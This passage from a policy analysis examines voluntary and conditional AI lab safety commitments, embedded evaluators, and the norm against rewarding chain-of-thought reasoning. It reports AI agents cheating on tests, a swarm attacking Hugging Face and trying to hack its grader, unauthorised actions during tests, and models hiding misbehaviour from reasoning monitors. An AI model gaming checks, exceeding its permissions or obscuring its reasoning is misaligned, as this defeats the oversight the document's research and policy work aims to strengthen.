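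The third step may be the most useful for training constraints, because it could supply the kind of inside evaluator that Fudenberg and Koh suggest. But under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's own controls work, so it could confirm a rule about rewards only if the company had adopted one. Rivals would learn the result only if the auditor had permission to tell them.

The government has since added an overseer and a timetable. On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its first action followed an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By mid-October, the task force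 had adopted a charter and told the labs to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed on the first deadlines. Each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

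These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, because by early January it should be clear whether each company has hired an auditor. What the minimum standards require matters more, and the published terms leave that largely to the companies, so they could set themselves lenient standards, as the groups in Del Ponte and colleagues' experiment did with their limits.

### Promises beside behaviour

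Another way to judge companies is to test their models. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheated on their tasks in 25 scenarios. The table lists some of the results beside the promises each developer had made.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Accord 2026 |
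|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI and Anthropic, which scored highest for keeping the 2023 commitments, also have the lowest cheating rates in the table. xAI, which made no promise in 2023, has a much higher rate. But Google scored third, and one of its models cheated more than any other listed. With only four companies, the link between keeping promises and cheating less could easily be a coincidence.

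The difference between Google's two models is the most informative result. One cheated almost eight times as often as the other, even though Google's public commitments were the same for both, so the difference must come from something about the individual models. Training is a likely cause, since Google may have penalised cheating in one model's reward and not in the other's. That could be because it reserves its most careful training for its best model, or because it learned how to prevent cheating only after it finished the older one.

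Several other explanations are possible. A weaker model may cheat more often because it can't do the task honestly. The software around a model, its instructions and the time it has to think can change its behaviour without any change in training. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. The 25 scenarios are a small sample of the tasks people give to agents, so a different selection might change the ranking.

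A low rate doesn't prove careful training in general either. A developer that trained its model on scenarios similar to Gray Swan's could get a good score without making the model more honest elsewhere, much as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the blackmail test. To show that training caused a difference, researchers would have to vary one model's training and keep everything else the same, as Kutasov and colleagues did at Anthropic, but outsiders can't do that with a closed model.

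Even if training does explain the differences, developers have a commercial reason to stop their models from cheating. Someone who pays for a working program doesn't want one that merely passes the tests. A lab might train its models not to cheat even if it had promised nothing and didn't care what its rivals did. The results suggest that some developers haven't tried to do this, or have failed, even though their customers would benefit directly. Developers have less reason to try when a constraint mainly protects people other than their customers.

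### Whether the promises changed anything

One reading of this record is that the promises created practices that did not exist before. The Frontier Model Forum began in July 2023, the month of the first White House commitments, and later wrote guidance on the frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. The US AI Safety Institute set up a consortium that all 16 companies joined, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute access to their models. People who spoke to Transformer valued the commitments as a first step that was faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see how possible rules worked in practice.

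On the second reading, companies promised what they already meant to do. They would have described their models' capabilities anyway, because customers want to know them. Many earned points for labelling sound and images even though their models don't produce any. The early signatories' higher scores also fit this reading, since the companies most willing to sign may have had the least to change. The overlap between the 2026 accord and earlier promises suggests that a company can sign the same commitment more than once and get credit each time.

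The evidence supports each reading for different practices. Promises seem most likely to have made a difference where a company needed a partner, such as a government institute to test its models or a forum for sharing information about risks. A company can't set these up alone, and a public agreement gives everyone a date and a reason to begin. Even here the timing is only suggestive, because growing public alarm about AI in 2023 might have led to the same institutions without any commitments. There is little public evidence that the promises changed much about work a company does alone and in private, such as guarding its model weights.

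Training is part of that private work. No company promised a specific training rule in any of these agreements, so the record can't show whether companies would have kept one. The accord could provide a first test. If a company's minimum standards in January 2027 include a training rule it did not follow before, and its auditor confirms that staff now follow it, that would be better evidence that promises change what companies do than anything in the 2023 scores.

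## When a company makes its promise depend on its rivals

A developer that promises a costly safety measure risks falling behind rivals that make no such promise. A conditional commitment reduces that risk because it binds only if rivals do something comparable. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced an unconditional promise to pause with several conditional ones, citing the collective-action problem.

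### From a promise to pause to a recommendation

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and promised to pause if its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards. It was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic rewrote much of the policy in October 2024 but kept its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". In May 2025, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* still had a section headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling".

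This went further than the White House commitments because it would have required a lab without the necessary safeguards to stop training more powerful models. In Seoul, companies later made a similar promise not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Both promises covered whether to train a model and left companies free to choose its data and rewards.

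Anthropic also relaxed some details over time. In the version history on its website, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges finishing one round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, it dropped sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its stronger security standard had to stop, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk.

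The larger change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that can automate AI research, for example, Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, including training data or processes that conflict with its published principles for Claude. It recommends that every frontier developer go further and make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, for instance because training has not given them dangerous goals. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

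The company's own plans are also less binding than the old promise. Anthropic lists them in a public roadmap and grades its progress, but it describes them as goals, not hard commitments. It has promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

### What triggers what

An appendix to the policy lists the commitments that depend on competitors. The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, those that pass a threshold for automating AI research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, models pass if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, within a factor of five. They also pass if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means two years' normal progress in one.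 In Anthropic's example, effective computing (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) that normally grows 9-fold in a year would have to grow about 81-fold (9 × 9).

| Situation | What sets off the commitment | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
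| Competitors are careful | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a similar argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence of a significant improvement that it could copy for similar or less effort or cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

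The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, although the collective-action problem is most severe there. It also does not promise to delay when the evidence is unclear, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, so its commitments favour going ahead when it is uncertain.

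Anthropic accepts extra duties if it justifies going ahead partly by the risks that other companies' models already pose. It must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must approve the risk report. These duties make the decision more visible but don't prevent Anthropic from going ahead.

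The commitment to match a better safeguard may be the most useful one for training constraints, because it applies to models of any capability. If a rival published a cheap method of safety training that worked better than Anthropic's, Anthropic would have to make a serious effort to match the results. That would be very hard if the rival kept the method secret.

Anthropic has left these three commitments in place since February but changed some of the surrounding text. In April, it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and the current version says it would "strongly consider" doing so. In July, it clarified that steady progress would not cross the research threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. A lab whose AI only offset a slowdown elsewhere would therefore not trigger the promises to delay.

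The Financial Times reported just before Anthropic's stock-market debut in November that the company had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Even crossing the research threshold would not by itself require Anthropic to delay, because both promises to delay also depend on evidence about competitors.

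### Whether a lone pause helps

Anthropic's argument for the change is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one lab stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the lab that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. PC Gamer quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

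How much a lab achieves by pausing alone depends on the kind of danger. Suppose each of five labs independently has a 5% chance of causing a disaster this year. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If one lab stops, that chance falls by about 4 percentage points, to about 19%. Each lab can truthfully say that stopping alone would leave most of the danger in place, although all five could remove it by stopping together. But if the danger is that a criminal could get the same help from any of the five models, one lab's pause removes almost none of it. The argument that pausing alone achieves little is stronger for misuse than for accidents caused by a lab's own model.

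The argument also assumes that rivals would not respond to a pause. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, they slow down when one firm convincingly commits to a safer course. And the argument is about pausing, which would make a lab lose its lead. Filtering data with less than 1% of the training computation would not have that effect, so a developer can't use this argument to put off such a small training constraint until its rivals adopt it.

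Critics object that a promise was never a commitment if the company drops it when keeping it becomes a disadvantage. A promise matters only when the company would otherwise have reason to act differently. Anthropic acknowledged in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the promise before competition had fully tested it. Rivals now have less reason to believe its next promise. Anthropic can answer that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a good defence against the charge of breaking its word, but it also means the original promise was weaker than many people thought.

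A different reply is that a promise nobody expects a company to keep misleads the public. Lawmakers who believed it might think a law unnecessary. GovAI concludes that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't follow. It also fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new roadmap and reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

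Honesty is a convincing reason for Anthropic to withdraw a promise it no longer meant to keep, but it doesn't explain why the replacement requires strong evidence before the company must hold back. Anthropic could just as honestly have promised to delay unless it had strong evidence that a rival was being careless.

### Rival clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company lower its safety requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

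In the 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommends its safeguards to the whole industry, arguing that they protect society only if all relevant developers provide similar protection. It warns that its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures. This condition is less specific, since the company doesn't say how many developers must adopt them or what standard of evidence it would use.

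When nobody can tell what rivals are doing, OpenAI's rule is stricter than Anthropic's, because OpenAI needs evidence about a rival before it can relax, whereas Anthropic doesn't have to delay until it has evidence. The weakness of OpenAI's rule is that OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions hold. None of the three clauses mentions a particular reward or type of training data, so they affect training mainly by allowing or delaying it.

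### How a conditional promise about training could work

If several labs want to stop using users' votes as a reward, but each fears losing customers if it acts alone, they could sign a pledge that takes effect once enough of them have joined. The pledge would need to specify how many labs must sign and a clear trigger, such as a date after which the rule applies to every new training run. The trigger should come before the expensive part of training, so that no lab spends money training under the rule and then finds that its rivals have backed out.

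The required number matters a great deal. In the original example, there are five developers, adopting costs each adopter 3, and each adopter gives everyone a benefit of 1. The table shows what one developer gets by signing or refusing, if all signatories keep their word.

| Others that have signed | Four needed: sign | Four needed: refuse | Five needed: sign | Five needed: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
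| Four | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two or fewer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the pledge takes effect only when all five developers sign, signing never leaves a developer worse off, and nobody can free ride. But a single refusal can stop the whole agreement. If four signatures are enough, the pledge survives one refusal, but each developer would like to be the one that refuses. Requiring everyone to sign suits a small group of similar labs. It would fail if one of the five were an open-weight developer that had already ruled out signing.

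The labs would also need a way to verify that each of them was following the rule. An inspector could check each signatory's reward code and training records and tell the others only whether it had complied. The labs would have to specify in the pledge what happened after a breach, because if the first violation ended the agreement, any single lab could end it. Competition law may also limit what rivals can agree to.

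Even well-designed conditional promises can result in no lab adopting the safety practice. Two labs that each promise "I will if you will" both keep their word if neither does anything. They are in an assurance game, so one still has to adopt it first or both must start on the same day.

Matching clauses can also lower standards. Suppose three labs have safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and a fourth releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 3. If each of the three may relax as long as it stays above the fourth, all three could drop to 4 without breaking a promise. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but each step down looks less harmful once the other labs have relaxed. One solution is to promise a minimum unconditionally and make only the more expensive measures depend on what rivals do.

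### The turn towards pacing in 2026

In early June, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development. OpenAI argued instead that week that governments should decide the pace of innovation, not any one lab or company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic's conditions for a pause were that the leading labs take part and have a credible way to show they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

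In July, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement in which they asked for tools to pace development. The companies later jointly signed a letter of the same name, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Over the summer, both companies slowed some of their work without waiting for an agreement. OpenAI introduced new safety practices in August after finding that its upcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Days earlier, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 1 September, Anthropic had paused some training because Claude models took unauthorised actions during tests. Fortune (2026) describes an OpenAI system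 that alerts staff to worrying model activity within 30 minutes and automatically pauses the activity if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a similar blocking system and moved about 150 product engineers to security work.

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

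Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access immediately, whatever its rivals did. The other steps need coordination, and Amodei noted that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

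This fits with Anthropic's refusal in February to promise a unilateral pause. A company sacrifices much less by letting evaluators in than by giving up its lead, and without evaluators nobody could verify a conditional promise. Amodei wanted them to examine training processes as well as finished models, which would be necessary to verify a promise about training.

Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that heads of some of the largest AI companies had backed the call. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented. Altman also pledged that OpenAI would match the offer of employee-level access. Agreeing to a general slowdown commits a company to little, so Altman's pledge is the better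 test of whether one lab's example can change another's behaviour.

### What the evaluators can see

Within a week of the essay, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

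By 15 October, a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. The team's six members have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, but Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

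OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations and presents their work as a pilot.

| Organisation at OpenAI | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far |
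| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and correct training runs |

Embedded evaluators work under narrower terms than employees. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months, with rules that limit its access. The pilot in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lasts six weeks. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

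In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the work but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge. He added that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the stronger promise. Many safety researchers agreed that the pilot fell far short, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic's example seems to have moved OpenAI part of the way, but the accord may have had as much influence.

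These pilots are still an advance for training constraints. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model shortly before release, when they could no longer catch problems that arose earlier. OpenAI now offers its assessors source code, training data and records of the changes it made during training, depending on what each assessment needs. An assessor with those materials could check whether a company followed a rule about rewards. But OpenAI's assessors are examining its existing practices, and rivals learn only what the assessors publish. A conditional pledge would need similar access at every signatory for as long as it lasted.

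### What one lab did without the others

On 30 November, Anthropic went further on its own. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights and improve alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay, and called six weeks very substantial when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Parekh reports that the pause will last until Anthropic improves the filters that detect misuse, and that more than 100 additional technical staff are moving to safety and security work.

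These steps are evidence that a lab will sometimes make a large sacrifice without a promise from its rivals. They are weaker evidence about training constraints, because a delay gives staff time to improve training but doesn't determine what they should change. Amodei calls the steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can reverse them.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains why a company acting alone can influence others. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. This could work for training constraints that customers never see, since researchers hear about a lab's methods from colleagues. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but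 suspects that some candidates name a practice only to seem a good fit. His larger objection is that Anthropic must stay near the front to have this influence, and that staying there pushes its rivals to build more powerful AI faster as well as more carefully.

The waiting period that Anthropic announced the same day is the clearest sign of how much rivals still matter. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. According to Parekh, Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind every frontier company, which is four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted alone. Part of the difference may be caution about an untested rule, but the collective-action problem would also lead a company to accept a shorter wait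 when its rivals are not bound by it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 for a policy framework on the pace of development.

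## One constraint in practice: not rewarding the model's written reasoning

Through an industry association, leading labs have backed one norm that constrains training itself: developers should not reward a reasoning model for how its chain of thought looks. They may reward the final answer or action, but not the written reasoning. Labs adopted the norm voluntarily and nobody enforces it. Two of them have since reported breaking it by accident.

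### Why a developer might reward good-looking reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning models that exploit a flaw in a test or manipulate data often write about it openly in their chain of thought, in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack". An obvious remedy is to penalise such passages during training. In an online reply to Korbak and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project predicted that companies would face commercial and public-relations pressure to do this, because they would then notice less bad behaviour after release. A developer may also want reasoning that is shorter, follows a certain style or contains nothing offensive, especially if customers can read it.

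There is also a safety argument for rewarding reasoning. In process supervision, the developer scores the steps a model takes as well as its final answer, which should favour methods that people understand and approve of. Jacob Hilton, another commenter, pointed out that safety researchers had recommended this only a few years earlier. He quoted a 2023 OpenAI paper that found a negative alignment tax, meaning that rewarding good steps in mathematics made the model better at it. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of the position paper's senior authors, disputed that there had been a consensus, and recalled that many people at OpenAI already wanted to keep the chain of thought out of the reward. SAVeR², the method that kept the loss in reasoning ability near zero, still uses the idea by penalising harmful content in the chain of thought.

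The objection to rewarding written reasoning is that a model can learn to make its reasoning look better without behaving any better. Suppose a coding model cheats on 10% of its tasks and mentions the cheating in its reasoning 90% of the time. An automated monitor that reads the reasoning and flags problems will then flag 9% of tasks. The developer starts penalising any mention of cheating, and the flags fall to 1.8%. The model may now cheat on only 2% of tasks and still mention it 90% of the time, or it may cheat as often as before and mention it only 18% of the time. Both cases produce the same flag rate, so the developer can no longer use the monitor to tell whether the model is cheating less.

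If the reward depends only on the outcome, the model gains nothing directly from reasoning that looks good. Its chain of thought can then contain information that training has discouraged the model from showing in its answers. That information helps monitors. In tests described in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that saw only a model's actions and final answers did far worse than monitors that read its reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running at the time.

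### From a finding to an industry norm

The norm began with *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, which Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in March 2025. Its finding, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* states it in general terms, is that using a monitor of the reasoning as part of the reward makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Baker and colleagues proposed that developers leave the reasoning alone, even though penalising bad thoughts might bring some immediate improvement.

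Korbak and colleagues turned this into a joint position in July 2025. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, and government and independent research groups, but they wrote as individuals and did not commit their employers. They asked developers to create tests of monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. For instance, if monitorability fell during a training run, a developer might go back to an earlier saved version of the model.

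The paper did not call for a ban on rewarding the reasoning. It said it was plausible, though far from clear, that some kinds of process supervision could make models much safer, and warned that a firm commitment to protect the chain of thought might rule these out. A developer might reasonably accept slightly less monitorability in exchange for much better behaviour. Kokotajlo welcomed the paper because everyone now knew that everyone else knew the danger, but noted that it did not commit anyone to anything. Such shared knowledge helps more in an assurance game than in a prisoner's dilemma.

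The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (January 2026) made the idea an industry recommendation, advising developers to prefer, "all else equal", not to train chains of thought to "look nice". With the same qualification, it recommended designing models that have to write out long reasoning, until researchers find another way to see as much of what a model is doing. It declined to recommend that companies show the raw reasoning to the public, because that would create pressure to tidy it up. Labs give up little by following this part of the advice, since many already have a commercial reason to hide the reasoning, which rivals could use to train their own models.

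The hedge matters because a developer gives something up by following a training constraint only when all else is not equal. If rewarding the reasoning would make a model safer, cheaper or more popular, a developer can do it and still claim to follow the norm. The brief adds that its recommendations are one consideration among many, and that process supervision may be the right approach even if it reduces monitorability. Its one example of a sacrifice is that a developer might turn down a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. It doesn't say how large a gain would justify the change.

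### The monitorability tax

The cost that Baker and colleagues described has become known as the monitorability tax. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a September 2025 report by Delaney, Guest and Araujo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, used the term for the overall cost to a developer of keeping its models monitorable, and weighed that cost against the benefit to society. It differs from the alignment tax of refusal training because the developer accepts it to preserve a way of inspecting the model, and the model itself may behave no better.

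The tax has two parts. The part that comes from leaving the reasoning out of the reward is usually small, since the developer can still reward correct answers. The part that comes from keeping a design that reasons in words could become very large. In the standard design behind most language models, a long series of steps that each depend on earlier ones has to pass through the written text, which works as the model's memory. Researchers are developing models that instead pass information from step to step as lists of numbers, without turning it into words. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes a growing body of such work, which gives up readable reasoning for efficiency. A lab that used one of these designs would have no written reasoning to reward, so it could follow the rule about rewards without keeping its model's reasoning readable.

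Delaney and colleagues see the choice of design as a collective-action problem whose remedy depends on the size of the tax. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, by one of the report's authors, sets out the options.

| Cost of staying monitorable | Form of coordination |
|---|---|
| Relatively low | Companies agree voluntarily to keep reasoning monitorable |
| Too high for a voluntary agreement | A government requires monitorable reasoning in all sufficiently advanced models, or buys only from companies that provide it |
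| High enough that development might move abroad | Governments, above all those of the United States and China, make an international agreement |

Nobody yet knows which row applies. The author asked an informal group of technical AI safety people how much more efficient wordless reasoning would be by the time AI matched general human abilities. The median guess was tenfold, though they disagreed enormously. At that ratio, a lab that kept readable reasoning would need $10 million of computing for work that a rival could do for $1 million. The author suspected that labs could not coordinate to resist an advantage above roughly threefold. These are guesses from a small, unrepresentative group, but they suggest that voluntary agreement could work for the rule about rewards and fail for the rule about design.

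Temporary restraint could even backfire. If labs held back for a few years and then gave up, they might apply all their accumulated computing power to the new designs at once, causing a sudden jump in capability. The author was undecided but leaned towards preserving readable reasoning, which would at least give researchers more time to study models they can partly understand.

### Breaches that nobody intended

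Anthropic's record shows that even a constraint that requires little sacrifice takes work to follow. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) states that the company did not train its model Claude Mythos Preview against monitoring of the chain of thought, with two exceptions. Some of the fine-tuning examples came from earlier models' transcripts and had been screened by filters with access to the reasoning. More seriously, a technical error gave the reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task).

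The error affected three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had already released. Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thought some effect was plausible. By the time Anthropic disclosed the error, its staff were using Mythos Preview widely and selected customers had access to it.

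Similar mistakes had happened before. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a separate error in Opus 4.6's training, which exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of the older Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not told its staff clearly whether to avoid this.

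Redwood estimated that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that a process to catch most faulty tasks before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. The first figure is easy to believe. If someone had inspected exactly what the reward code received in 100 randomly chosen episodes, about eight would have shown the fault, and the chance of missing it would have been about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have had at most about a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. The second is less certain, since Redwood was openly speculating about how Anthropic organises its work. It guessed that many groups built training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this fault.

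OpenAI, which Redwood had praised for apparently avoiding the problem, turned out to have made the same kind of mistake. It built a system to detect training on the chain of thought, ran it over past training, and found that some graders had seen the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the model's attempts, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI concluded that the error had probably done little damage, because seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores and the models' monitorability scores had stayed fairly constant.

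Redwood mostly agreed, judging that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models. It was still concerned because a training run can be so large that even very weak pressure has an effect, and because the usual tests might miss changes in rare but important passages of reasoning. OpenAI would not reveal how much reinforcement learning it had done because that is commercially sensitive, so outsiders could not settle the question.

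This doesn't look like free riding, because neither lab seems to have broken the rule to get ahead, and following it took a few weeks of one person's time. Each lab also benefits from informative reasoning, which helps staff find faults in their tests and training tasks. A lab therefore has reason to adopt the rule even if others don't, as in the five-developer example when the cost is below 1. The labs did adopt it, but good intentions were not enough to make a large organisation follow it. Redwood noted that Anthropic's safety case for Mythos Preview did not depend much on monitoring the reasoning, so the company had less reason to check compliance with the rule carefully than to check the main parts of its safety plan.

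### What the labs disclose

Outsiders know about these breaches only because the labs reported them. Labs have been inconsistent about disclosing whether they train on the model's written reasoning. In 2025, OpenAI stated that it had put no direct training pressure on GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning. Anthropic did not disclose its practice for Claude Sonnet 4.5 until it released Claude Haiku 4.5, and it left the information out again for Claude Opus 4.5. Google DeepMind and xAI had said nothing about their practices by late 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have since given much more detail, including about their mistakes.

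Test results are now easier to find. Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 on five points: whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and relevant design details, how readable the reasoning is, whether it reflects what the model actually computes, how much harmful behaviour monitors miss, and how much monitors gain from reading the reasoning. All three labs fully disclosed the last point and partly disclosed the other four. The labs define and measure these points differently, so readers can't reliably rank the labs against each other. The audit did not cover xAI, Meta or any open-weight lab.

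None of the five points covers whether the lab rewards the model's written reasoning. Davies and Bearman considered measures of training pressure but preferred test results, because outsiders often can't verify claims about training and labs are reluctant to reveal commercially sensitive details. They hope that shared disclosure will reassure each lab that its rivals are also making sacrifices to keep their models monitorable. Public test results can give only indirect reassurance that rivals are following the rule against rewarding the reasoning.

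The release of GPT-6 Astra tested whether publicity is enough. OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information. OpenAI called preserving monitorability "a core goal of the research program" and released the model the same day. Google DeepMind has also described its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, as harder to monitor than earlier ones, though the company still found the model's reasoning legible and informative.

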